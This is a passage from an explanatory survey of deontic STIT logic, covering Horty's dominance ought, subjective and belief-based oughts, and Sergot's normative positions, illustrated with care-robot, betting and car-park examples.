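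The result is more awkward for a robot whose program leaves it only one response. If the model includes only what the robot will do, the robot has one choice cell and deliberatively sees to nothing. A designer who wants to discuss the robot's own duties has to also model the options its program rejects.

### Can simultaneous choices constrain each other?

Sergot (2021), in *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit*, collects the reasons for assuming independence. Ming Xu argues that an option isn't a real choice for an agent unless taking it is "exclusively up to the agent". Belnap and Perloff argue that one agent's choices can affect what is open to another only if they come earlier in the chain of causes, so simultaneous choices can't have this effect.

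Belnap and Perloff also answer an apparent counterexample. Porthos can use some coins to repay a debt, and Athos can use the same coins to buy meals, but there aren't enough for both. They reply that if Porthos can guarantee that the coins repay the debt, then Athos can't guarantee the meals, because he needs Porthos to leave the coins alone. The everyday word "can" is too loose to show this. They think a genuine counterexample would have to be as peculiar as the linked particles of quantum mechanics.

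Sergot isn't convinced. In his example there are two agents, a and b, and each can move from one room to another, but they can't both move at once. There are only three histories:

| | b stays | b moves |
|---|---|---|
| **a stays** | 1 | 3 |
| **a moves** | 2 | impossible |

The choice cells for a are {1, 3} and {2}, and those for b are {1, 2} and {3}. No history belongs to both {2} and {3}, so independence fails. The supposedly impossible nesting also becomes true on history 2, where agent a deliberatively sees to it that b deliberatively sees to it that b stays.

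A defender of independence can reply that the agents choose whether to try to move, not whether to move. Herzig and colleagues make a similar distinction with two people at a narrow door, and think independence is more plausible for trying than for acting. Suppose that if both agents try, they get stuck and neither moves. The empty square then contains a history, so independence holds again.

The repaired model includes a case missing from the first, in which both agents try. Here a sees to it that b stays, because a's attempt blocks b whatever b does. But b doesn't see to it that b stays, because b's attempt would have succeeded if a had held back. An investigator asking why a robot never left the room could therefore get a different answer depending on whether the model recorded movements or attempts.

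More detail isn't always available or worth having. Sergot points out that modellers sometimes treat sequential actions as simultaneous, and he thinks independence is unwanted in those models. Belnap and Perloff do the same when the order seems unimportant, which gives his view some support. Their causal argument applies to truly simultaneous choices, but a single step in a model of a robot may cover several seconds, so the choices within it may happen in sequence.

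For machines, Sergot's position seems more practical. Robots share doorways, chargers and lifts, and a designer should be able to specify that two of them can't use the same one at once. Dropping independence doesn't change the definitions of either operator or the results about refraining and ability, since none of them depends on it. But the designer can no longer assume that one agent's options don't depend on what another is doing, and has to check this for each model.

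### Weaker logics, and logics with names for actions

"Brings it about" logics make fewer assumptions about action than STIT does. Dag Elgesem's version, as Herzig and colleagues describe it, shares Sergot's two assumptions about E_a and adds two more. If an agent brings about A and brings about B, the agent brings about both together, and no agent brings about a tautology. The logic doesn't use a tree of histories or assume that agents are independent.

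One agent can therefore bring it about that another brings something about, written E_a E_b A. Some logicians accept the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself, so E_a E_b A implies E_a A. Elgesem rejects this implication. Nicolas Troquard suggests that a and b bring about A together, and Felipe Santos and colleagues use separate operators for direct and indirect action. If a hospital manager gets a robot to lock a door, then on the first view the manager has locked it too.

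The weaker logic can express this dispute, but it doesn't explain what it means to bring something about. In Elgesem's models, a function simply picks out the situations in which an agent exercises its ability to reach a given goal. STIT logic derives agency from the options the agent had, which an engineer can check.

Unlike STIT logic, propositional dynamic logic, which computer scientists developed for reasoning about programs, names the actions. A formula can express that A will be true after every possible run of a program, and programs can include sequences, choices, tests and loops. Herzig and colleagues give the example of chopping at a tree until it is down. Engineers write robot controllers in a similar way. But the standard version can only express what could happen if an agent performed an action, not that the agent is performing it now.

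### Why Horty and Pacuit added action types

The lack of names for actions became a problem when logicians combined STIT with knowledge. *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit, 2017) added action types, kinds of action that an agent can perform at more than one moment. It used them to define what an agent does knowingly and what it knows how to do.

The difficulty appears in a hypothetical case where Ann's medicine is in one of two identical bottles and the robot doesn't know which. If it is in the left bottle, taking that bottle guarantees that she gets it, and the same holds for the right. Either way, the robot has a choice that guarantees the result, and it knows that it has one. It is therefore able, in the STIT sense, to give Ann her medicine, even though it doesn't know how.

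The robot lacks a single action that works in both situations. Ordinary STIT models can't express this directly, because the two situations are different moments and a choice cell is a set of histories through one moment. Nothing in the model marks a cell at the first moment and a cell at the second as the same action, "take the left bottle". Action types add that label. The robot knows how to give Ann her medicine if some type of action available to it guarantees the result in every situation it can't rule out. Neither type does here, so the robot should ask somebody.

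Other logicians doubt that action types are necessary. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, accept that Horty and Pacuit's approach solves their puzzles about knowledge and action, but object that it has major technical disadvantages. *Doing without action types* (2020) presents a version of STIT with knowledge but no types, which can simulate the analyses of ability that use them, so types aren't strictly needed to represent knowing how.

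Sergot thinks STIT needs them anyway, though he wonders whether the result would still be STIT. A good practical reason to agree with him is that some rules are about methods, such as a rule against lifting patients by their arms. If Ben ends up safely in his chair either way, we can't tell from the outcome whether the robot obeyed. A designer could add the sentence "the robot lifts Ben by the arms" to the model and treat it as one more outcome, but that is close to naming the action.

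## What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

STIT logic can express that the robot's choice guarantees that Ben gets help, but it needs something more to express that the robot ought to make that choice. Deontic logicians have often treated what an agent ought to do ("the robot ought to help Ben") as a special case of what ought to be ("Ben ought to get help"). Horty argues in his 2001 book that this is a mistake.

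### The Meinong-Chisholm analysis

The special-case view is named after the philosophers Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm. According to EASSS, Chisholm suggested in 1964 that "a ought to bring it about that A" can be defined as "it ought to be that a brings it about that A", which is written O[a]A in STIT notation.

Horty interprets O by assigning each history a number that measures how good it is. OA is true at a moment if A holds on all the best histories passing through that moment. The best available histories replace the ideal worlds of standard deontic logic, and all the laws of that logic still hold.

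This definition also includes the earlier solution for broken duties, in which the duty and its remedy apply at different times. In one of Horty's examples, someone ought to fly to visit an aunt. Boarding the plane has value 10, staying and phoning her has value 4, and staying without phoning has value 0. Before departure, the history with the flight is best, so the traveller ought to board. Once the plane has left without the traveller, that history is no longer available, and the traveller ought to phone.

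However, restricting O to histories that are still possible oddly implies that whatever is settled ought to be, because it holds on every history, including the best ones. In the book review *Agency and Deontic Logic, by John F. Horty*, McNamara points out that some children will certainly die of starvation, and that this ought not to be so. On Horty's definition, these deaths ought to be, and it can't be true that they ought not to be.

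The Meinong-Chisholm analysis handles some tricky cases. Karen has $10,000 and offers it for a horse, and the owner may accept or refuse. On the best history the owner accepts and Karen ends up $10,000 poorer, so it ought to be that she is $10,000 poorer. She could guarantee that by throwing the money away, but she has no duty to. The analysis implies no such duty, because even on the best history the owner could have refused, so her offer doesn't guarantee that she loses the money.

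Peter Geach objected that Fred dances with Ginger exactly when Ginger dances with Fred, so under the analysis, if either has a duty to dance, both do. Horty replies that "Fred sees to it that they dance" and "Ginger sees to it that they dance" are different statements, even though the dance is the same. McNamara accepts the distinction but finds the example strange because neither dancer can refuse in Horty's model. If Ginger could refuse, Fred would have no choice that guarantees a dance.

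### The gambling problem

Horty's main counterexample is a bet. You can stake $5 or keep it. If you gamble and win, you end up with $10; if you lose, you have nothing. The value of each history is the money you have at the end:

| | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Gamble** | 10 | 0 |

| | No bet |
|---|---|
| **Keep the $5** | 5 |

Let G stand for "you gamble". The single best history is the one where you gamble and win. On that history your choice guarantees that you gamble, so [a]G is true there. O[a]G is therefore true, which means you ought to gamble. You would have the same duty if your chance of winning were one in a million, because the analysis uses only the best history.

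The analysis can also miss a duty. Suppose a win only returns your $5. Gambling can't leave you better off and might cost you $5, so you ought to keep the money. But gambling and winning is as good as not gambling, so both kinds of history are among the best. The analysis therefore implies neither that you ought to gamble nor that you ought not to.

McNamara suggests that defenders of the analysis might answer the original counterexample by rejecting weakening. The counterexample starts from the premises that it ought to be that you win and that you can't win without gambling, then uses weakening to conclude that it ought to be that you gamble. Defenders who reject this step would need a new definition of "ought to be", however, because weakening holds on any definition that requires only truth on all the best histories.

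### The dominance ought

Horty proposed in 1996 that we should compare actions instead of looking for the best history. The basic idea comes from decision theory: one action is better than another if it does at least as well whatever everyone else does, and sometimes does better. Here is the definition in steps:

1. Each history has a value, which is the same for every agent and at every moment.
2. For two sets of histories X and Y, X ≤ Y if every history in Y is at least as good as every history in X.
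3. A state, for agent a, is one combination of simultaneous choices by all the other agents.
4. Action K′ is at least as good as action K if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every state S. K′ dominates K if K′ is at least as good as K, but K isn't at least as good as K′.
5. An action is optimal if no other available action dominates it.
6. ⊙[a]A, which reads "a ought to see to it that A", is true if every optimal action guarantees A.

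The gambling case has no other agents, so there is only one state. Gambling gives {10, 0} and keeping the money gives {5}. Neither set is at least as good as the other, so both actions are optimal and you have no duty either way. If a win only returns your stake, gambling gives {5, 0}, keeping the money dominates, and ⊙[a]¬G is true.

Neither kind of ought therefore implies the other. In the original bet, it ought to be that you gamble, but you have no duty to gamble. In the second bet, you have a duty not to gamble, but O¬G is false because gambling and winning is among the best outcomes.

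The states matter when there are other agents. In an example from Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10* (2019), a set of course notes, a student decides whether to study while an administrator picks the examiner. These values fit the story:

| | Hard examiner | Easy examiner |
|---|---|---|
| **Study** | 4 | 8 |
| **Slack off** | 1 | 6 |

The student ought to study, because studying is better than slacking off whichever examiner the administrator chooses. The administrator's choices are the states, so we compare the two actions within each state. Comparing all the outcomes together wouldn't rank the actions, because slacking off with an easy examiner is better than studying with a hard one.

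The student's choice must not affect which column comes about. If the columns were "pass" and "fail", with values of 4 and 0 for studying and 6 and 2 for slacking off, slacking off would be better in each column. But that is a bad argument for slacking off, because studying makes a pass more likely. Horty's definition avoids this mistake by using only the simultaneous choices of other agents as states, and he assumes that those choices are independent of the student's. Sergot's proposal to drop independence for robots that share a doorway would cause a problem for this definition, because it would treat an impossible combination of choices, which contains no histories, as a tie.

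Chance events don't count as states either. Suppose the ward lights might fail just as the robot decides whether to go to Ben. Going is worth 10 if the lights stay on and 4 if they fail, while staying is worth 6 if they stay on and 0 if they fail. Going is better either way, but the robot has no duty to go. Because no agent controls the lights, every outcome of going is compared with every outcome of staying, and going when the lights fail (4) is worth less than staying when they don't (6). A designer can give the robot the duty by modelling the lights as an extra agent.

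The definition above also needs adjusting when there are infinitely many actions. If a robot can fill Ann's glass to any level short of the brim, and fuller is always better, then no action is optimal. Under Horty's general condition, ⊙[a]A holds exactly when every action K that does not guarantee A is dominated by some action K′, where K′ and every action at least as good as K′ guarantee A. The robot therefore ought to fill the glass more than halfway.

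### When everyone does their duty and the group fails

Horty extends the definition to groups by treating one choice from each member, taken together, as a single group action. A group can then have a duty that no member has individually.

In another example from the Ruhr University Bochum notes, Rick and Morty are organising a party. It would be best if two particular people, here called Alice and Bob, both got invitations:

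| | Morty invites Alice | Morty invites Bob | Morty does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rick invites Alice** | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| **Rick invites Bob** | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| **Rick does nothing** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For Rick, inviting either Alice or Bob dominates doing nothing, but neither invitation dominates the other. So he ought to invite one of them, and it doesn't matter which. Morty has the same duty. As a group, Rick and Morty have two optimal actions, and both Alice and Bob are invited in each. The group therefore ought to see to it that both are invited.

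If Rick and Morty both invite Alice, each has done his duty, but the group has failed and Bob stays at home. Two care robots could fail in the same way by going to the same patient.

A group can also do its duty while its members fail in theirs. Suppose the host will be happy if Rick or Morty brings wine, or if Rick brings snacks and Morty brings beer. Each can guarantee that the host will be happy only by bringing wine, so each ought to bring wine. If they bring snacks and beer instead, the group still makes the host happy, as it ought to, but neither member has done what he ought to do.

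Horty also studies what he calls orthodox act utilitarianism, which judges an action against what the other agents are actually doing. If Morty is inviting Alice, Rick ought to invite Bob. This rules out the mistake at the party but not every failure of coordination. Suppose the robot and the nurse can lift Ben safely together, with value 10. If neither lifts, he waits on the floor, with value 6. If only one lifts, he gets hurt, with value 0. When neither lifts, each is taking the best action given the other's choice, so on the orthodox view both have done their duty. The dominance view doesn't require either of them to lift.

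Building robots that each do their own duty therefore isn't enough to make a good team. The designer also has to give them a shared plan, or some way to agree on one.

### Too few duties, and where the values come from

McNamara's most serious objection is that people have far too few duties under the dominance ought. Suppose you have to drive to an appointment. At any junction another driver could run a red light and kill you, which would be worse than staying at home. Driving therefore doesn't dominate staying at home, so under the dominance ought you have no duty to keep the appointment.

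The trip to the dentist has the same structure as the bet. Arriving is better than staying at home, which is better than dying on the way, just as $10 is better than $5, which is better than nothing. The dominance ought depends only on the order of the values, so it gives the same result for the trip as for the gamble. A care robot would also lose most of its duties, because someone could always trip over it in the corridor.

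The obvious fix is to add probabilities. Horty avoids this because he thinks the probabilities of other people's choices are often unavailable or meaningless. McNamara grants that dominance may be reasonable if you have no idea what others will do. But drivers do have some idea, even if they can't put a number on the risk.

Some people will also object to basing a logic of duty on the value of outcomes, because they think you should keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good. Horty's partial answer is that the values don't have to measure happiness, so a designer can give a low value to any history containing a broken promise.

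Expressing moral rules through the values of histories doesn't work for every rule. Suppose you shouldn't lie even to stop two other people from lying. If lies lower the value of a history, two lies will presumably lower it more than one, so on this approach you ought to lie. To avoid this, your own lie would have to count for more in your duties than other people's lies, but Horty gives each history one value for all agents.

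A more technical reply is that the logic doesn't need numerical utilities. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, use their earlier result that Horty's models can be turned into equivalent ones without utilities, which also helps with automated proof. But a designer who uses the simpler models has to specify directly which outcomes each agent's duties allow, and loses Horty's explanation of where those duties come from.

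Removing the numbers also leaves some debatable laws in place. For example, one agent can't have a duty to see to it that A while another has a duty to see to it that ¬A, because each would need a choice that guaranteed its result, and independence rules that out. So if two robots have each promised the only wheelchair to a different patient, they can't both have a duty to deliver it.

### Betting on a hidden coin

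The dominance ought also does not depend on what the agent knows. Horty uses three bets to show this in his 2019 work on epistemic oughts, which are obligations that do depend on knowledge. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) describes the bets and Horty's solution.

Someone puts a coin on a table and hides it from you. You can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. Only the payoffs, in euros, differ between the cases:

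| | Correct bet | Wrong bet | No bet | Dominance ought | What seems right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1** | 10 | 0 | 5 | you ought to bet | no duty to bet |
| **Case 2** | 10 | 0 | 10 | no duty to refrain | you ought not to bet |
| **Case 3** | 10 | 0 | 0 | you ought to win | no duty to win |

In case 1, the only optimal action is to bet on heads if the coin is heads up and on tails if it is tails up. Either way you ought to bet, so you know that you ought to bet, even though you might lose everything. The dominance ought did not require you to bet in the original gamble, where the result was still open. Here the coin is already on the table, so the theory evaluates your options as if you could see it.

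In case 2, not betting guarantees you the full €10. But a correct bet also gets you €10, so the dominance ought doesn't require you to refrain. In case 3, you know that you ought to win, but you can't use this advice because you don't know how to win.

Horty solves these problems with the action types that he and Pacuit had added to STIT. He compares types such as "bet on heads" across all the situations you can't tell apart. In case 1, betting on heads gives 10 or 0 and not betting gives 5 either way, so neither is better. In case 2, not betting gives 10 either way, so it is better than either bet. In case 3, no type of action guarantees a win, so you have no duty to win.

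Ramírez Abarca and Broersen raise two main technical objections to this method. Horty's models tie knowledge to moments, so the ordinary knowledge operator can't express that you know which action you are taking. In his models, situations you can't tell apart must also offer the same types of action, and expressing this requirement takes infinitely many axioms.

They use two oughts instead, an idea they had sketched in 2018. The objective ought is Horty's dominance ought. The subjective ought depends on a comparison of actions, each taken together with its counterparts in all the situations the agent can't tell apart. The agent has a subjective duty to see to it that A if every action optimal in this comparison guarantees A in all those situations.

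This gives the right answers for the three bets without using action types. In case 3, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen list not betting as one of the subjectively optimal actions. That looks like a slip, since by their definition each bet dominates not betting because it might win €10 and can't leave you worse off. So you have a subjective duty to bet, though still no duty to win, which seems right.

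The subjective ought has other attractive properties. If you have a subjective duty, you know that you have it and can knowingly fulfil it. The logic also has a complete set of axioms. However, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove this using models with separate values for objective and subjective duties, and they admit that they have no philosophical reason for using separate values.

They also assume that agents know only what their own present actions guarantee. A robot therefore can't know that the nurse is now going to Ben unless its own choice guarantees that she is. This assumption fits a model in which simultaneous choices are hidden and independent, but it fits less well if the robot can see her walking down the corridor.

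The account also still misses some duties. In the earlier example of the robot with Ann's medicine and two identical bottles, giving her the right bottle straight away is worth 10, giving her the wrong one 0, and asking the nurse first 9. The robot obviously ought to ask. But giving her either bottle might be worth 10, so asking doesn't dominate, and the robot has no subjective duty to ask.

### Duties based on belief

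Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, add the probabilities that Horty wanted to avoid. Their third ought depends on the agent's beliefs. They calculate each action's expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by the probability the agent gives it, then adding the results. The agent ought to see to a result if every action with the highest expected utility guarantees it.

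If the robot thinks each bottle is equally likely to be the right one, picking either has an expected utility of 5. Asking has an expected utility of 9, so the robot ought to ask. The driver also ought to keep the appointment, as long as a fatal crash seems unlikely enough. With even odds, the original $5 bet still creates no duty, because gambling and keeping the money both have an expected utility of 5.

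Their own example is based on the 1982 film *The Verdict*. A patient who needs urgent surgery ate an hour before arriving at the hospital, and the anaesthetic is deadly to anyone who has eaten recently. Because of a mistake in the chart, the doctor thinks the patient has probably fasted. She gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies.

Giving the anaesthetic is worth 1 if the patient has fasted and −1 if the patient has eaten, and withholding it is worth 0. The doctor thinks there is a 90% chance that the patient has fasted, so giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The three oughts give different results:

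| | If the patient has fasted | If the patient has eaten |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | give it | withhold it |
| **Subjective** | no duty either way | no duty either way |
| **Belief-based** | give it | give it |

The belief-based ought explains why the doctor's choice was reasonable, which matters when deciding whether to blame her.

However, this result depends heavily on the exact values assigned to the outcomes, which the dominance ought doesn't require. In this model the patient's death is only as bad as successful preparation for surgery is good, so the doctor ought to give the anaesthetic even if she thinks there is a 49% chance that it will kill the patient. If death is worth −100 instead, the expected utility at her actual confidence is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, and she ought to withhold it.

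The belief-based ought can even require an action that is never better than the alternative and is sometimes worse. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen mention a variant where giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it 1 if the patient has fasted, and both are worth 0 if the patient has eaten. The doctor has a subjective duty to give it. But the belief-based ought depends on probabilities calculated from everything the doctor knows, including which action she is taking. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the patient has fasted if she gives the anaesthetic, and a 90% chance if she doesn't. Giving it then has an expected utility of 0.2 and withholding it has 0.9, so her belief-based duty is to withhold it.

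This is the same conflict as in Newcomb's puzzle, which the Bochum notes also discuss. A predictor who is right 90% of the time offers you two boxes, an open one containing €1,000 and a closed one. The closed box contains €1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes gets you €1,000 more. But if you use your own choice as evidence about what is in the closed box, taking it alone has an expected payoff of €900,000, against €101,000 for taking both.

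Philosophers still disagree about what to do in Newcomb's puzzle. The medical case is easier, because the doctor's decision can't change what the patient ate an hour ago. A designer can avoid the problem by requiring the machine's beliefs about the past to stay the same whichever action it considers.

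## Normative positions: Sergot's map of duties and permissions between agents

The dominance ought derives duties from the values of outcomes. Many machines will instead work under existing rules, such as a hospital's rules about who may open a patient's file. Such rules are often incomplete. "Nurses may open the file" doesn't settle whether a nurse has to open it, or whether a porter may stop her. The theory of normative positions lists every way to complete such a rule. A normative position is a complete and consistent specification of what given agents may, must and must not bring about in some matter.

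### Hohfeld's duties, claims and privileges

The theory began as an attempt to make the work of an American jurist precise. Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, split what lawyers loosely call "rights" into several relations between two people. Four of them concern what somebody must or may do:

- **Duty:** X owes it to Y to do something.
- **Claim:** Y has a claim against X that X do it. This is the same relation from Y's side, so Hohfeld calls duty and claim correlatives.
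- **Privilege:** X has no duty to Y to refrain from doing it.
- **No-claim:** Y has no claim against X that X do it.

Hohfeld uses the word "opposite" for two different relations. He calls claim and no-claim opposites, and also duty and privilege, but a person can have both a duty and a privilege to do the same thing. Suppose X owns some land and has promised Y to go onto it. X then has a duty to enter. X also has the privilege of entering, which Hohfeld explains, in a passage reproduced in *Hohfeld on Rights*, is the negation of a duty to stay off. Y, however, can't have both a claim and a no-claim that X enter. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) calls this asymmetry strange.

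### Combining obligation with action

Stig Kanger, and later Lars Lindahl, replaced Hohfeld's terms with formulas that combine O and P with an action operator. Sergot uses the same language. The logic of O is essentially standard deontic logic. The only assumptions about E_a are still that whatever a brings about is true and that logically equivalent results are interchangeable.

The position of "not" in a formula now affects its meaning. In an example from Rong and Ding, an agent a has the privilege of publishing a paper. Let S mean that the paper is published. The privilege could be written as ¬O E_a ¬S (a has no duty to keep the paper unpublished) or P E_a S (a may get it published). Suppose only the head of a laboratory may submit its papers. A junior researcher has no duty to keep the paper unpublished but may not get it published, so the first formula is true and the second is false.

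Sergot applies the language to a library book. Let R mean that the book is back by the due date. The borrower, b, has a duty to return it, O E_b R. This is the Meinong-Chisholm form that Horty criticised, and Sergot acknowledges that it may not capture everything we mean by b's obligation. It also leaves open the position of anybody else, a. There are three possibilities:

- a must bring it about that the book is returned too: O E_a R
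- a may do so but needn't: P E_a R ∧ P¬E_a R
- a may not do so: ¬P E_a R

Both agents can have the duty, but if b returns the book without any contribution from a, then a has failed in a duty even though the book is back on the shelf. A designer who cares only about the book should use the formula OR, or O(E_a R ∨ E_b R) if one of the two agents has to be responsible for its return.

### From three acts to seven positions

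To find every possible position for one agent, we start with what the agent might do. For an agent a and a state of affairs F, exactly one of these is true:

1. E_a F (a brings it about that F)
2. E_a ¬F (a brings it about that ¬F)
3. ¬E_a F ∧ ¬E_a ¬F (a does neither)

The first two exclude each other because they would make F both true and false. Lindahl's analysis amounts to asking whether each of the three is permitted. Three yes-or-no answers give eight combinations. One of them, in which nothing is permitted, is impossible, because a would have to avoid all three and one of them is bound to happen. That leaves seven positions. Here they are for a door, where F means that the door is locked:

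| | May bring about "locked" | May bring about "unlocked" | May do neither | In short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1** | yes | yes | yes | free to choose |
| **T2** | yes | no | yes | may lock it, mustn't unlock it |
| **T3** | yes | yes | no | must settle it one way or the other |
| **T4** | no | yes | yes | may unlock it, mustn't lock it |
| **T5** | yes | no | no | must lock it |
| **T6** | no | no | yes | must leave it alone |
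| **T7** | no | yes | no | must unlock it |

The logician David Makinson described the general method in 1986. We choose a set of formulas, add their negations, and form every maximal consistent conjunction. A conjunction is maximal consistent if it doesn't contradict itself but would if we added any other formula from the set. Because the set contains the negation of each of its formulas, exactly one of these conjunctions is true in any situation.

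The set of positions depends on the formulas we start with. Kanger's scheme covers whether a must or may bring about F, and whether a must or may bring about ¬F, but not whether a may do neither. It therefore doesn't separate T1 from T3, and gives six positions instead of seven. Sergot shows why the difference matters with the example of a judge who may see to it that a prisoner is imprisoned, and may see to it that he isn't, but must do one or the other. The judge is in position T3, but Kanger's scheme would put the judge in the same position as one who may also do nothing.

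### Counting the positions of two agents

For two agents, a and b, we can pair each position for a with each position for b. Kanger's six positions give 36 pairs, of which 10 are contradictory, leaving 26. Lindahl's seven give 49 pairs, of which 14 are contradictory, leaving 35.

In every contradictory pair, one agent must bring about a result, which makes that result obligatory, while the other may bring about its opposite, which makes the opposite permissible. Real rulebooks can easily contain such a conflict, for example if one page requires the porter to lock a door and another allows the nurse to unlock it. The map excludes these conflicts because standard deontic logic doesn't allow them. Sergot's method also works with weaker deontic logics, but then some of the shortcuts for calculating positions no longer apply.

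Pairing individual positions also leaves out rules about what the agents do together. In an example that Sergot adapts from Lindahl, a and b are neighbours and F means that there is a fence between their properties. Each may put up a fence, and neither may see to it that there isn't one. Neither has an individual duty to put one up, so both are in position T2. If the local council requires a fence but doesn't care which of them builds it, they aren't allowed to both do nothing. The duty is then O(E_a F ∨ E_b F), while O E_a F and O E_b F are both false. If the council doesn't require a fence, they may both do nothing. Both neighbours are in T2 either way, so the 35 pairs can't distinguish between the two cases.

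Lindahl therefore also considered joint acts. Each neighbour has three options, so there are nine combinations, but two are impossible because one neighbour would bring about F while the other brought about ¬F. Each of the remaining seven is either permitted or forbidden, and at least one must be permitted, which gives 2⁷ − 1 = 127 positions.

If both neighbours do nothing, there may still be a fence, perhaps because somebody else built it. Splitting this joint act according to whether F is true gives eight acts and 2⁸ − 1 = 255 positions. As long as we don't put one action operator inside another, this is effectively the finest analysis for two agents and one state of affairs.

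| Analysis | Calculation | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Kanger, agents considered separately | 6 × 6 − 10 | 26 |
| Lindahl, agents considered separately | 7 × 7 − 14 | 35 |
| Lindahl, joint acts | 2⁷ − 1 | 127 |
| Sergot, joint acts and whether F is true | 2⁸ − 1 | 255 |

The extra detail can matter even for one agent. Suppose a may put up a fence, remove it or leave things as they are. There might still be a rule that any fence has to be a's doing, O(F → E_a F). Then a may leave things alone only when there is no fence. Lindahl's T1 doesn't settle whether there is such a rule.

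Sergot also extends the method to any finite number of agents and states of affairs. The extended method can express, for example, that a neighbour may put up a fence at the front or at the back, but not both.

### What "permitted" leaves open in a car park

The computer scientist Ronald Lee proposed a language in which rules label actions "permitted", "obligatory" or "forbidden". His example was a university car park where administrators may park freely. Sergot adds that administrator a has two cars, administrator b is in disgrace and banned from the car park, and a gatekeeper, g, controls access. C1 and C2 mean that a's first and second cars, respectively, are parked there, and C3 means that b's car is.

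The rule that a may park gives us PC1 and PC2, but leaves several questions unanswered:

- May both of a's cars be there at once? PC1 and PC2 don't imply P(C1 ∧ C2).
- If a's car is there, must a have brought that about, or may somebody else have done it?
- May a see to it that b's car is not parked?
- Must the gatekeeper let a in? In Hohfeld's terms, a might have only a privilege of parking, or also a claim against the gatekeeper.

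Even a simple prohibition is easy to formalize wrongly. Presumably b may not park a's car, but ¬P E_b C1 is too strong because it can also rule out b helping a to park it. Suppose the car breaks down at the entrance and b helps a push it into a space. Both may then have brought it about that the car is parked. If the rules allow this, P(E_a C1 ∧ E_b C1) is true, and so is P E_b C1, which contradicts the prohibition. The designer probably wanted ¬P(E_b C1 ∧ ¬E_a C1), which forbids b to park the car without a.

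Sergot points out that the car park could just as well be a computer file. A parked car becomes an entry in the file, and the gatekeeper becomes a person or program that controls access. The designer has to decide whether two entries may be stored together, whether one user may delete another's entry, and whether an entry may be there if its owner didn't put it there. Andrew Jones and Sergot analysed a similar problem in the early 1990s, when they took a vague statement of who could see sensitive records in a hospital database and tried to turn it into a precise specification.

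### Finding a position by asking questions

Nobody could choose a position by reading through the full list. With m agents and n states of affairs, there are 2^((m+1)n) joint acts. The car park example, with a passer-by added, has four people and three cars. It therefore has 32,768 joint acts, and the number of positions has 9,865 digits.

In 2001 Sergot described a computer program that narrows down the positions by asking the user questions. It doesn't need a general theorem prover, because in this deontic logic a position is determined by the set of acts it permits, and any non-empty set is consistent. The program starts with a coarse description of the acts and gradually adds detail. If an act is forbidden, so is every more detailed version of it, and if an act is permitted, at least one of its more detailed versions must be permitted.

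Suppose the user starts by answering that there must be a fence. This rules out every act without one. When the program brings in agent a, two acts remain: a brings about the fence, or there is a fence that a didn't bring about. Two acts have three non-empty sets, so there are three positions to choose from:

1. a must bring about the fence: O E_a F
2. there must be a fence, but a may not bring it about: OF ∧ ¬P E_a F
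3. there must be a fence, and a may bring it about but needn't: OF ∧ P E_a F ∧ P¬E_a F

For the two administrators and three cars, Sergot splits the problem into a's cars and b's car. Settling these two smaller problems takes about a dozen questions, and settling how they combine takes about a dozen more. If the user can't answer a question, the program leaves it open and returns several possible positions instead of one.

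This seems a sensible way to find gaps in a rulebook, since the people who run the car park may never have considered whether a's two cars can be there together. But the user still has to understand each question, and the pushed car example shows how easy it is to answer wrongly.

Sergot and Richards (2001) used the car park to examine how practical the theory is, and extended it to one agent's control over another. For example, P E_g ¬E_b C3 means that the gatekeeper is permitted to see to it that b doesn't bring it about that b's car is parked. When one agent controls another in a single matter, the extended theory distinguishes 16 acts and therefore 65,535 positions. If E is a STIT operator under which one agent can't see to it that another sees to something, there are 12 acts and 4,095 positions. Sergot doubts that this much detail is worthwhile, and warns that it may offer "a level of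 precision that is simply unusable in practice".

### Beneficiaries, powers and time

Unlike Hohfeld's duties, the obligations in these positions aren't owed to anyone. If r is the care robot and M means that Ann gets her medicine, O E_r M doesn't specify whether the robot's duty is to Ann or to the hospital. This matters when the robot fails and somebody has to decide who is entitled to complain.

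Lindahl suggested that x owes it to y that F if, necessarily, x wrongs y whenever F is false. Sergot finds this promising and combines it with the assumptions that wronging anyone violates the norms and that it is always possible to avoid violating them. Together, these imply that duties to different people can never conflict. If a robot owes Ann the ward's only wheelchair, it can't also owe it to Ben, even if it has promised the wheelchair to both.

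Another approach labels each obligation with both parties, writing O_ab A for "a owes it to b that A". Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, apply standard deontic logic separately to each pair of agents, so the robot's promises to Ann and Ben are consistent. But this doesn't determine what the robot ought to do overall. Rong and Ding leave out the second label because they would need principles for combining duties to different people into an overall duty, a problem they set aside.

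The labels help separate a complex right into the simpler rights it contains. Markovich and colleagues show that a right to privacy might include a claim against a company, which must give you a way to keep others from accessing some information. It might also include the freedom not to reveal the information yourself, and an immunity against anyone else imposing a duty on you to reveal it.

Immunity belongs to a second group of Hohfeld's relations, which concern the power to change what people must or may do. The theory of normative positions doesn't cover this group. Legal power differs from permission and practical ability. In an example from Makinson, somebody can have the power to marry a couple without having permission or a practical opportunity to do so.

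Markovich and colleagues express agent a's power to impose a duty on agent b as ◇E_a O_ba E_b F, meaning that a could bring it about that b owes it to a to bring about F. Rong and Ding put the new duty at the next moment, because in their STIT logic nobody's present choice can change what anyone ought to do now. If b offers to sell a phone to agent a, then a has a choice after which a must pay and b must hand over the phone. Rong and Ding admit that their formula does not distinguish legal power from physical ability, since it implies that a loses the power when a cannot accept.

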